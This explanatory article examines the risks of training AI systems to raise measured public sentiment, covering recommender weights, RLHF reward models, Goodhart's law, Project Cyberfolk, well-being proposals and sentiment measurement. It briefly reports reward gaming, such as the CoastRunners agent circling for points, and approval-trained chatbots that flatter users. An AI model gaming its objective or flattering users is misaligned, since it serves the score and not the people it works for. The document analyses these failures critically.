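# Risks of steering AI systems toward measured aggregate public sentiment

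## What it means to steer AI by public sentiment

Steering AI by public sentiment means building or training an AI system to raise a sentiment score, a number that stands for how a population feels. The score can draw on surveys, the wording of messages, clicks, ratings or other traces that people leave. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. When a system serves more than one person, the question is whose wants it should follow. Under this approach, it should follow everybody's, which are found by measuring how everybody feels.

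Proposals to govern by measured happiness are older than computers. They have a particular appeal for AI because steering a system by sentiment seems to settle which values it should have without anyone writing down a moral principle. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of getting values into a machine from the normative problem of choosing them. Gabriel doubts that any method of learning from data avoids the normative problem, because somebody still has to decide which data to use and whose behaviour counts, and people's existing choices can be mistaken.

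### The loop

The proposal has six steps, and the last feeds back into the first. An imaginary city can illustrate them. Its council runs an AI assistant that answers residents' questions about buses, permits and benefits and sends them notices. The council has decided to tune the assistant to residents' mood.

1. People feel something. The council cancels the number 14 bus. Some residents are furious, most do not notice, and a few on the old route enjoy the quiet.
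2. The city collects traces of those feelings. The assistant stores the text of every chat and shows a row of smiley faces at the end. A text-message survey asks a thousand residents each week how they felt yesterday.
3. A model infers feelings from the traces. Most residents never get the survey, so the city's engineers train a model on the people who answered it. The model then assigns everyone else a mood between 0 and 10 on the strength of what they typed.
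4. An aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's reports into one result, produces the score. This city takes a plain average and gets 6.2. The furious, the indifferent and the pleased all disappear into the same figure.
5. The system acts to raise the score. The assistant varies the wording and timing of its notices and keeps whatever tends to come before a rise. Perhaps it ends up mentioning the replacement bus before the cancelled one, or holding bad news until a sunny Saturday.
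6. Those acts change what people feel next. Residents who got the gentler notice are calmer, they write calmer messages, and the messages go into next week's score.

The middle step of the loop, inferring users' satisfaction from their behaviour, is already ordinary engineering. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, a 2026 paper on the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, trains a model to classify a user's behaviours as good or bad signs and use them to predict how satisfied the user was.

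This arrangement differs from an opinion poll because its last step feeds back into its first. A pollster hopes to leave opinion unchanged, but the city's assistant partly produces the mood it measures. Such a change in what people want or feel is called a preference shift. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) review research on how long-term chatbot use may change people. They worry, among other things, that a companion chatbot that rarely expresses anger or disappointment could make users less tolerant of people, who express both. They do not treat training methods as the only cause, but a system that learns from satisfaction in the moment gets no signal about a change that takes a year.

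### Four things that "sentiment" can mean

One resident of the city is in a bad mood this morning because it is raining, but she rates her life as a whole 8 out of 10. She disapproves of the bus cut, but if she spent a weekend studying the council's budget, she might decide that she would rather lose the bus than the clinic. Her mood, her life satisfaction, her current opinion of the cut and her considered judgment all reflect how she feels or what she thinks, but a system that raised one of them could leave the others unchanged or lower them.

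Momentary mood and satisfaction with life are the kinds of sentiment that statisticians have studied most. The OECD (2025) guidelines on measuring subjective well-being distinguish between affect, which is a person's feelings or emotional state, usually at a particular point in time, and life evaluation, which is a reflective assessment of one's life or some part of it. They also include eudaimonia, roughly the sense that what one does is worthwhile. Surveys use different questions for affect and life evaluation. For affect, the polling company Gallup asks people whether they smiled or laughed a lot yesterday. For life evaluation, it asks them to picture a ladder with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0, and to say where they stand.

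A country can rank very differently on questions about emotions and on the ladder question. Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?*, which covers 144 countries and areas in 2024, ranks Indonesia first for laughter, with 92% of adults having smiled or laughed a lot the day before. *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a World Happiness Report chapter by Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), ranks Indonesia 87th of 147 on the ladder question, with an average of 5.617. Finland leads that ranking with 7.764 but is not among Gallup's top five for laughter or enjoyment. Helliwell and colleagues explain that the events of the day account well for emotions, while the circumstances of a whole life account better for the ladder, although people's emotions also help to predict their place on it. A system that took the top-scoring country as its model would copy Indonesia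 if it used the laughter question and Finland if it used the ladder.

Approval is different because it is about something outside the person. Examples include a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer and a poll rating for a mayor. The OECD's definition of subjective well-being excludes trust in government for a similar reason. Such trust is a perception, but not an evaluation or experience of one's own life. Approval is also the easiest of the four to collect, which partly explains why so many systems rely on it.

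Considered judgement is what people conclude after they have learned about an issue and argued it through. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* contrasts it with the "surface impressions" that ordinary polls record. In the Lab's method, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing material, spends a weekend discussing the issue and questioning experts, then answers the same questionnaire again. At a 2011 event in South Korea, the share who wanted to continue humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%, and the share who thought the South should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. Before anyone builds an AI system to follow public opinion on such an issue, someone has to decide whether public opinion means the answers people give before deliberation or after it.

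Gabriel, a philosopher of alignment, similarly distinguishes revealed preferences, which show in behaviour, from ideal preferences, which a person would have if rational and informed, and distinguishes both from the person's interests. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against making any preference the goal, because people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons. It treats preferences as informative about those deeper things.

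### Watching a score and aiming at it

Most sentiment scores today exist for people to read. Gallup's *Emotional Wellbeing* reports a Positive Experience Index of 70 for the world in 2025, the average of the shares of adults who said that the day before they had enjoyed themselves (70%), felt well rested (71%), learned or done something interesting (54%), smiled or laughed a lot (72%) and been treated with respect (83%). By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries also collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, and over half had built measures of subjective well-being into national initiatives, some of which inform the budget. Even in budgeting, officials read these measures alongside other evidence and can decide that they are misleading.

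A score becomes a target when a system is built or trained to raise it. In the imaginary city, a councillor who sees 6.2 on a dashboard is watching the score, while the assistant that rewrites its notices to reach 6.3 is targeting it. Targeting the score changes the effect of its errors. If the mood model counts politeness as happiness, the councillor gets a slightly wrong picture of the city, but the assistant has an incentive to make residents polite.

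Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs how Facebook built a measure of user sentiment into its News Feed algorithm. For years, the company had asked a panel of thousands of people which content they found most meaningful. Around the start of 2018, it made "meaningful social interactions" the goal of the team that ran News Feed. It also trained a model to predict those interactions and added the predictions to the feed's objective function, the code that defines how good a possible output is. These steps differ because a team can notice when the number has gone up for a silly reason, while an objective function includes no such check unless somebody writes one in.

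### Recommenders, reward models and proxies

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular user from a very large stock, such as the posts in a feed or the next video. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual sequence. The software removes forbidden material, picks about 500 candidates, gives each a score, sorts them, and adjusts the order so that the top of the list covers more than one topic. The score is mainly a weighted sum of predictions about engagement, which means what users do with content, such as clicking, replying, sharing or lingering. On X, formerly Twitter, a predicted reply carried a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). The weights that X published in August 2026 lowered the figure for replies to 5.0.

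Changing those weights can reverse the order of two posts even when the predictions about the user stay the same. In an example with invented probabilities, only replies and likes count, with weights of 13.5 and 0.5. A post with a 4% chance of a reply and a 5% chance of a like scores 13.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.565. It ranks above a post with a 1% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like, which scores 0.335. If the reply weight falls to 5.0, the scores become 0.225 and 0.25, and the second post ranks higher. The paper on X distinguishes predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, from deciding what each reaction is worth, which is a judgement the platform makes.

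Chatbots learn from approval by another route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard recipe. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer *y* a single number *r*(*y*). They fit it so that the gap between two answers' numbers matches how often people prefer one to the other:

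$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means about 73% of annotators would choose the higher-scoring answer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they began with. In terms of the city's loop, the reward model infers what people like and aggregates it in a single step. The method treats disagreement among annotators as noise around a shared opinion, so it applies an aggregation rule even if no one on the project chose one.

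Replies on X and annotators' picks are both proxies, measurable things that stand in for what somebody really wants. They match it only loosely. As Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, people reply to posts because they are angry and watch videos out of temptation. A loose proxy may be good enough for monitoring and still fail as a target. A measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. Sometimes people who gain from a high number cheat. Sometimes the optimiser finds an action that raises the number and achieves nothing else. Gabriel gives the example of a program trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, which went round in circles collecting points and never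 finished the race. A measure can also become less accurate without anyone exploiting it. Thorburn and colleagues note that if a platform makes the "like" button bigger, people press it more and each press means less.

### Why the evidence comes from partial versions

Systems that measure a whole population's mood or satisfaction and act solely to raise it are rare. Facebook's survey-driven feed is about as close as a large platform has come, but the link from "meaningful interactions" to well-being rested on earlier research about active and passive use of social media. Facebook published no account of whether its users ended up better off. Platforms also mix their targets. Thorburn and colleagues say that no platform optimises for engagement alone, because the formulas include other terms, such as penalties for low-quality news.

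Chatbot training offers a partial example of another kind of steering. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a chatbot's reply. They then used it to train the chatbot, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They say other signals could also have worked, such as a thumbs-up, the sentiment of the user's next message, or whether the user comes back the next day. They call the hearts a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction.

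Developers settle for hearts and clicks partly because these signals are plentiful. Gallup's ladder question typically yields around 1,000 answers per country per year. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages, but that was still enough for a training set of a million labelled examples. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) calls long-term well-being a major open problem for such systems because designers would have to define it for the context, measure it in a running product and optimise for outcomes months or years away.

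Most of the evidence on sentiment steering therefore comes from systems tuned on clicks, ratings and satisfaction surveys. It shows directly how optimisers affect such scores, but it is weaker evidence about a slow, carefully built measure of a nation's life satisfaction. Supporters of such a measure can fairly say that nobody has properly tested it.

Any attempt to steer AI by public sentiment, wholly or partly, must address questions at every step of the loop. These include which feeling matters, whose feelings go unrecorded, and whether the model infers the feeling correctly. They also include how a single number represents people who disagree, and whether the system will raise that number by improving lives or by some easier means. If the system also changes what people feel, there must be some standard for judging whether the change is an improvement.

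## Who has proposed steering by public happiness, and why

People have proposed steering by public happiness for two reasons. Some wanted governments to hear citizens who had no other way to be heard. Others thought economies or machines were already being steered by the wrong measure, such as national income or clicks, and wanted to replace it with a better one.

### A dial for the people of Chile

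In 1970 Chileans elected Salvador Allende, a socialist who planned to nationalise the country's major industries while respecting its constitution. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) describes how Fernando Flores, an official in Allende's government, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer in July 1971 for help in running the new state sector. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Their collaboration produced Project Cybersyn, which included a network of telex machines, software for detecting problems in factory data, an economic simulator and a prototype operations room with data screens. Allende said "At last, the people" when Beer, explaining his model of organisation, reached the top level, which he had reserved for the president.

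In March 1972 Beer drafted a companion to Cybersyn, which monitored factories. The new scheme, now known as Project Cyberfolk, dealt with the relation between government and public. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer bases the case for it on "variety", the number of different states a system can be in. Millions of people generate far more variety than a government can take in, so democracies reduce it through parties, local representatives and long gaps between elections. In the other direction, a bureaucracy expands a few decisions into rulings on individual cases. Beer thought this arrangement was slow but balanced. Television upset the balance, because ministers could now talk to every household daily while households still answered only at elections. He predicted that pressure would build up with no outlet and end in demonstrations, perhaps violence or revolt.

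Beer objected to asking people more often, whether through plebiscites, opinion polls or a computer that would collect reactions during a broadcast, because somebody has to write the questions. People then appear to support policies they dislike, and they cannot raise a matter that nobody has asked about. Some are not practised at analysing an issue or putting a view into words, and some will lie because they fear being identified. Whoever writes the questions could also use the system to condition the public.

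He therefore wanted a signal that didn't depend on a question. He called it "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. A person would turn a dial to any point between total disquiet and total satisfaction, weighing the reasons privately and not having to explain them. This deals well with loaded questions. If the imaginary city's council asks a resident only whether she likes the colour of the new buses, she can't say that she has lost the number 14 bus. With a dial, she can at least register her dissatisfaction, but nobody who reads it knows whether she is angry about the bus, the council or the weather.

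Descriptions of the hardware differ. Evgeny Morozov, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk*, says citizens would set the pointer in their own living rooms, with the devices linked over the existing television networks so that the government could read total national happiness at any moment. Beer's own text describes a more modest plan, in which a properly constituted sample of people would gather in official premises with a television set and roughly one meter for every three people. A simple circuit would add up the voltages, and the sum would drive a large meter in the studio, visible to both speakers and viewers. Beer had also kept a wall of the Cybersyn operations room blank for such a meter, so that the public could react while ministers argued on air.

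He expected much of the benefit to come from everyone seeing the same reading. His planned factory trial would have put a meter in every section and shown the total on a large meter at the works entrance and in the boss's office. A team fed up with late deliveries of raw material might turn its meter down, then notice on the way home that the plant's total was high. Its members would have to decide whether they had overreacted or should try to persuade their workmates. They would also know that the boss had seen the total.

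The meters were tried only on a small scale. Beer's son Simon, an electronic engineer, built ten meters on a single loop of wire, with another meter to show their sum. He had to slow its needle heavily because anyone might turn a knob at any time. About fifteen people, all friends within the project, tried the meters out on a lecturer. He found it exciting, but his friends soon learned to rig the reading and plotted to fluster him by swinging between approval and disapproval. The factory trial had not started when the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. Medina records that the new regime stopped work on Cybersyn, so nobody knows how a whole country would have used the meters.

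Beer worried more about delay than about cheating, which he thought no more dangerous than ballot rigging. People need time to work out how a policy will affect them. A public that reacts at once may swing wildly, and one that reacts slowly may be responding to events that are already over. He quotes Richard Crossman, a British minister who had just lost office, complaining that he had been blamed for his predecessor's foolish decisions and that his successor would get the credit for Crossman's wise ones. A faster meter does not fix that problem and could make it worse.

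Cyberfolk also left the last step of the loop to people. Ministers would have watched the needle and decided for themselves how to respond, and no machine would have adjusted policy to push it up. Still, a politician speaking on live television would have had a fairly strong reason to change the subject if the needle behind him fell.

### Happiness as the aim of government

Beer wanted to improve communication between people and their rulers, but did not specify what the rulers should aim for. Bhutan made happiness the aim. In the 1970s its king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, declared that Gross National Happiness mattered more than gross domestic product. The 2008 constitution requires the state to promote the conditions that enable people to pursue Gross National Happiness, which makes the state responsible for those conditions but not for how happy people feel.

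Bhutan's official index is correspondingly broad. It covers nine domains, among them psychological well-being, health, use of time, culture, governance and ecology, and for each indicator it asks whether a person has enough. Anyone with enough in about two thirds of the weighted indicators counts as happy. The index then subtracts the shortfall of everyone else:

$$\text{GNH} = 1 - (\text{share of people not yet happy}) \times (\text{average share of indicators in which they fall short})$$

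If half the population were not yet happy, and those people fell short in 40% of the indicators on average, the score would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Making the happy half happier would leave it at 0.8. A government can raise the score only by helping the people who are not yet happy, which a plain average of moods would not require.

In *Happiness: Lessons from a New Science* (2005), the economist Richard Layard makes the fullest modern argument for making measured happiness the goal of government. He revives Jeremy Bentham's principle that the best policy is the one that produces the most happiness. Layard argues that things like health and freedom ultimately matter because of how they make people feel, and that feeling good needs no further justification. He thinks governments can act on this principle because people's reports of their own happiness agree reasonably well with their friends'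 assessments and with measurements of brain activity. He also thinks that raising incomes, the usual substitute goal, has failed. Average reported happiness in rich countries barely changed during decades of income growth, because people get used to what they have and compare themselves with their neighbours.

Layard would give extra weight to the most miserable people, and he campaigned for much wider public provision of psychological therapy. His case is strongest for problems like depression, which causes a great deal of suffering but hardly shows in economic statistics. It depends heavily on the claim that happiness is the only thing that matters for its own sake, but a reader who rejects that claim can still accept that governments should measure misery and try to relieve it.

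### Replacing the metric inside the machine

The most literal proposal in AI came from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise human happiness in faces and voices and be built to increase it. Most later writers have wanted a slower, more cautious approach.

Writing for the Partnership on AI in 2020, Jonathan Stray points out that companies already run AI systems, and that nearly all such systems optimise something, often engagement or efficiency. A scheduling system that maximises efficiency can give workers erratic hours, though nobody chose that as a goal, because the calculation leaves out the harm to workers. Stray accepts that attempts to optimise for human happiness will produce mistakes, but argues that "doing nothing is also a mistake", because the optimisation will continue regardless.

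His remedy is to start with a measure of well-being that researchers have already tested, such as the standard survey question about satisfaction with life as a whole. The people the system affects should help choose the measure. Engineers then look for a proxy that they can collect from those people and also estimate for outputs the system has not yet produced. Managers judge the product team by that proxy. The team may add the proxy to the algorithm's objective function or make a change outside the algorithm, such as a feature that limits screen time. Throughout, someone keeps checking whether the measure still makes sense.

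Stray uses "well-being" to mean more than mood. He suggests measuring the income stability of people who find work through an app, so that the platform could spread fluctuations in demand among workers and over time. A ride-hailing service could measure the traffic jams it causes for people who never use it, and a shop's recommender could account for the carbon footprint of the products it promotes. These examples address a weakness in any score built only from users' reactions, which leaves out people who are affected by a service but don't use it.

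Stray says it matters most that communities choose what a platform should aim for, but this is the least developed part of his plan. Facebook and YouTube had already added measures of well-being or satisfaction to their systems, though Facebook's users had no part in deciding what "meaningful" interaction was supposed to achieve. Stray admits that it is not obvious how a platform would put that question to a billion people. He also expects Goodhart's law to undermine any measure eventually, and relies on the people who run the system to notice when a measure fails and replace it. He opposes optimising survey answers alone, which he says would fail in predictable ways.

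Choosing together is easier in a smaller community. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) discusses My Wellness Check, a system that university students and staff helped design during the COVID-19 pandemic. It assessed the community's mental health and well-being needs and used the results to inform community action. The designers drew on cybernetics, as Beer had, and their feedback loop also included people who could decide how to respond to a bad reading.

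### Language models built for well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about chatbots in *Position*. They argue that training on which reply people prefer works well for code and summaries but badly for advice about life. For example, a user might keep asking whether someone's ambiguous messages are a sign of romantic interest. A model trained on approval learns to answer that the other person is probably just busy. Any one of those replies may be fine, but over several weeks they can delay an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single reply will measure that harm. A good mentor or therapist, by contrast, earns trust partly by saying unwelcome things.

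The paper proposes that every provider offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that optimises for users' long-term well-being. The provider would measure success by asking consenting users, days or weeks later, about regret, clarity and progress toward their goals. Researchers could add established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Training a model on answers that arrive this slowly is the hard part, and the paper describes methods at very different costs. The cheapest scores each reply for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's side. A more expensive method trains a model to predict from half a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive compares whole conversations by how their users felt about them afterwards.

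Anderson and colleagues would keep helpfulness, emotional support, truthfulness and the user's control as separate targets instead of combining them into one score. They would set hard limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, and would weight the targets according to the role the user picks: a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator, or a coach who pushes back. Their proposal mainly serves the individual who opted in, with added constraints to protect other people and shared facts. They respond to the charge of paternalism by arguing that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and can overrule it, but they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Many users' follow-up answers would go into training the same model, so somebody would still have to decide how to combine them when what helps one person harms another.

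*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) goes much further in refusing a single target. Its writers include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper compares AI safety to psychology before it began to study happiness, when it knew a great deal about illness but had little to offer on what makes a life go well. A chatbot can pass every safety test and still flatter its users. The paper therefore proposes that developers test and train models for how well they support human flourishing, alongside the work on preventing harm.

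Laukkonen and colleagues, however, largely leave it to the people concerned to define flourishing. Philosophers have identified it with pleasure, with getting what one wants, with a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, and with the exercise of virtue, and Laukkonen and colleagues do not choose among these views. They warn against systems that treat well-being as a single objective to maximise, because people should decide for themselves how to live. They instead propose "polycentric" governance, in which there are many legitimate centres of oversight and communities adapt a common base model to their own values. A religious school and a secular clinic could then ask the same underlying model to support quite different ideas of a good life. This avoids forcing everyone into one average, but it offers little guidance on decisions that bind everyone at once. Even if the city gives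 each resident a differently tuned assistant, it must still make a single decision for all of them about whether to run the number 14 bus.

Among these papers, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) come closest to proposing a population score. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, they argue that economies optimise what they measure and that AI will amplify whatever objective it is given. Their Flourishing Metrics combine self-reports with behavioural and administrative data to measure the physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being of individuals, organisations and whole societies. A companion figure, Return on Flourishing, estimates how much flourishing an AI system or policy adds compared with what would have happened without it, and weighs that against the resources, risks and forgone alternatives.

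Ruan and colleagues propose an aggregate that takes account of how well-being is distributed and includes safeguards against trading one kind for another. If an employer's new AI system raised pay but left staff far more isolated, a simple sum could be positive. Under their safeguards, the lost relationships would still count as a loss that the pay rise could not cancel. They call flourishing a governing objective for AI, yet say that Return on Flourishing is not ready to be used as a reward function. The public has not specified the weights, nobody has calibrated them against data, and there has been no field trial. For now, it is a proposal for better accounts that people would read before deciding what to build or buy.

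These papers propose something far more elaborate than a crude mood score. Evidence that such a score misleads an optimiser would not refute them, because they already allow for that. But each safeguard they add (a longer delay, a separate dimension, a local definition) makes the signal slower, more expensive or harder to turn into an instruction a machine can follow. Steering by sentiment was attractive in large part because it was cheap and simple.

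### Why the idea keeps coming back

Elections come every few years and bundle hundreds of issues into one choice. With a weekly reading of how people feel, a government could learn within a month that a reform is making people miserable, while it can still reverse the reform. Beer needed only a loop of low-voltage wire for his factory. A modern service already holds the messages and ratings from which a model can estimate satisfaction, so another reading costs very little.

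Such a reading can also count people whom politics tends to overlook. A resident may never write to the council, may be unable to put her objection into the language of a public consultation, or may have given up on voting, but she still has feelings about her bus service. If each person's report carries the same weight, a well-organised lobby counts only in proportion to its numbers. A scale from 0 to 10 also records how strongly people feel, which a vote does not. But the measurement has to reach the people who are usually overlooked. A random sample can include them, whereas a system that learns from chat logs gets no data from them unless they use the chat.

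The most persuasive argument for anyone who runs a feed or a chatbot is a comparison with what companies optimise now. Critics object that long-term well-being is too noisy and too private to serve as a training target. Anderson and colleagues reply that developers already train on engagement and retention, which may shape people's lives just as much and which nobody audits for that effect. Even a rough measure of whether users are better off at least concerns the right thing, unlike a precise measure of whether they came back, though it might not continue to do so under heavy optimisation. The argument is weaker for governments than for platforms, because a sentiment score in a news feed would replace clicks, while in a city hall it would compete with elections, public hearings and councillors who have to give reasons for what they do.

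## How collective mood and satisfaction are measured

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine" that would continually register how much pleasure a person was feeling. Nobody has built one, so anyone who wants to measure a city's mood each week has to infer it from what people write, what they say in surveys or what they do. Each of these sources has its own errors, even when everybody is honest. Researchers usually test a new instrument by comparing its results with an established survey's. They report the match as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 (one measure falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

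### Counting happy words

Peter Dodds, Chris Danforth and their colleagues at the University of Vermont borrowed Edgeworth's idea for a humbler device, the Hedonometer, which counts words. Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, describe how they built it. They merged the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four sources (Twitter, Google Books, song lyrics and the *New York Times*) into a list of 10,222. Fifty people then rated each word from 1 to 9 according to how it made them feel. "Laughter" averaged 8.50, "food" 7.44, "the" 4.98 and "terrorist" 1.30. The happiness of a text *T* is the average rating of its words, weighted by how often each one appears:

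$$h(T) = \frac{\sum_i h(w_i)\, f_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

Here *h*(*w*ᵢ) is the rating of word *i* and *f*ᵢ is the number of times it occurs. Neutral words like "the" are so common that they would outweigh the rest, so the method leaves them out. *Happiness and the Patterns of Life* (2013), which applied the Hedonometer to tweets with known locations, ignored every word rated between 4 and 6.

Suppose the imaginary city's ticket machines fail for the third time in a week, and a resident sarcastically types "Love, love the crash. Hahaha." Without "the", four words remain: "love" (8.42) twice, "crash" (2.60) and "hahaha" (7.94). The score is (2 × 8.42 + 2.60 + 7.94) / 4 = 6.85, well on the happy side of 5.

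The Hedonometer is meant for enormous texts, so a short passage isn't quite a fair test of it. Dodds and colleagues had 4.6 billion tweets from 63 million users. In a sample that large, sarcasm should do little harm as long as it is equally common throughout. The researchers' word ratings agreed very closely (a rank correlation of 0.944) with those from an earlier study of about a thousand words that used Florida students. They acknowledge that Twitter's users don't resemble the American population, that some are bots or news organisations, and that the instrument measures passing mood rather than people's view of their lives.

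Slang is more common in some places than others, which can distort measures of mood based on word counts. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared more than a billion tweets with 1.73 million answers to Gallup surveys across 1,208 US counties. The Hedonometer's word list correlated with life satisfaction at −0.27, so counties with happier-sounding tweets tended to be less satisfied. LIWC, another widely used word list, had a similar correlation of −0.21. A few very common words caused much of this mismatch. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words that LIWC counted, and people used them more in poorer and less happy counties.

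Jaidka and colleagues found that deleting three words from the LIWC word list changed its correlation with reported happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Deleting 15 words from the Hedonometer's list changed its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. Both correlations became positive but were still weak, and the researchers needed the Gallup survey to identify which words to delete.

### Learning from survey answers

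Researchers can also avoid assuming which words are happy by giving a program the words people in each county use and the county's average survey answers. The program then finds which combinations of words go with which answers. When Jaidka and colleagues did this, their estimates correlated with Gallup's at 0.51 to 0.64. Models built on tweets from 2012 and 2013 also predicted well-being in 2015 and 2016 with only a small loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that text can show which places have higher well-being.

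Tweets that mention "taxes" and "mortgages" indicate higher life satisfaction in a county, even though the words sound gloomy, because people who write about them tend to have incomes and houses. An index of income and education alone correlated with life satisfaction at 0.59. Once the researchers controlled for income and education, most of the text measures lost much of their connection with well-being, although some still added information about happiness. A model like this can estimate well-being where data are missing, but it gives no reason to think that changing what residents tweet about would make a county happier.

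Estimating one person's feelings is much harder than estimating a county's average, in which individual quirks cancel out. Among 2,321 Facebook users who had answered the same survey questions, the trained models' correlations stayed below 0.25, so the text accounted for at most about 6% of the differences between people. The city's engineers had chosen this harder task, since they wanted to assign a mood to every resident who used the chat. However, *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness* calls language-based assessment a promising alternative to surveys, partly because it gives reasonably consistent results when researchers repeat it.

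Newer instruments use language models, which can take a whole sentence into account. Iacus, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index*, used a small model to label 2.6 billion American tweets on 46 aspects of well-being, from happiness to belief in God. The model rated each aspect it found in a tweet "low", "medium" or "high", which the researchers converted to −1, 0.5 and 1. A county's score for an aspect is the average over the tweets that express it. Before training for this task, the model classified 29% of cases correctly. After training, it classified 76% to 88% correctly on tweets it had not seen, depending on the number of training examples.

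Those percentages measure agreement with labels that people had checked, and the labels can go beyond what a tweet supports. One training example is a tweet by someone who is "not going to be able to sleep for the rest of the week". Its approved ratings are low for happiness, vitality, optimism, life satisfaction, hope and belonging to society. A friend reading the tweet would probably conclude only that the writer was tired. The index also correlated at just 0.62 with another sentiment index that a different model produced from the same tweets.

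As with Indonesia and Finland, the ranking of places depends on which feeling the index measures. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (Iacus and Porro, 2025) used this index to compare rural and urban counties. Life satisfaction rose steadily from the most urban counties to the most rural, while happiness fell.

In the hardest test so far, *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compared about 277 million tweets from 30 countries with the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs and attitudes. The online measures agreed almost perfectly with one another, in that countries whose tweets expressed more happiness also expressed more life satisfaction and less depression. The survey's measures were also fairly consistent with one another. But the correlation between online and surveyed well-being was only 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval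 from −0.08 to 0.58, so it might be zero. The correlation for religion was higher, at 0.58. Part of the gap in well-being may come from comparing slightly different things, since the online measure included anxiety and depression while the survey's included a sense of control over one's life. The result shows that indicators can agree closely with one another and still disagree with what people say in surveys. The researchers recommend using online and survey measures side by side.

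### Asking people

Researchers judge other measures against surveys, but survey answers depend on more than how people feel. Most surveys run for only a month or two in a country, so the season or a recent crisis can affect the results. Earlier questions can also affect them. In 2012 the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans in Gallup's daily poll rated their lives lower when the interviewer had just asked them about politics.

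A more basic difficulty is that the answers come as ranks. Somebody who says "very happy" is happier than she would be if she said "pretty happy", but the answer doesn't show by how much. In an invented example, two districts of the city answer a question with three options:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 1, 2, 3 | Average if scored 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
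| Riverside | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Hillside | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Hillside is happier if the three answers are evenly spaced, but Riverside is happier if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is twice as big as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". The answers don't show which spacing is right.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, take this further. Suppose Hillside had fewer people than Riverside in the bottom group and more in the top one. Hillside would then score higher however the answers were numbered. But "very happy" covers a range, so Riverside could still be happier on average if its very happy residents were ecstatic and Hillside's only just qualified. Economists usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that, unless both groups have exactly the same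 spread, a lopsided distribution can reverse the ranking. They also re-examined nine well-known results, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and found that none held without assumptions of this kind. Their tests also rejected the idea that different groups use the answer scale in the same way.

*The comparability of subjective scales*, which defends satisfaction surveys, separates whether equal steps on the scale reflect equal differences in satisfaction from whether different people use the scale in the same way. It argues that a scale with slightly unequal steps is still useful, so replies to Bond and Lang have mostly tried to find out how unequal the steps are.

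Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, examined one of the disputed results, the claim that economic growth has not made Americans happier. As national income rose between 1973 and 2006, the share of "very happy" people fell, but so did the share of "not too happy" people. When the answers are scored at equal intervals, average happiness fell slightly. For it to have risen, the gap between the bottom two answers would have to be more than 2.11 times the gap between the top two. That is conceivable, but no spacing produced a statistically significant rise. Their method assumes that growth doesn't change the average happiness of the people who give each answer, which is the kind of assumption Bond and Lang dispute.

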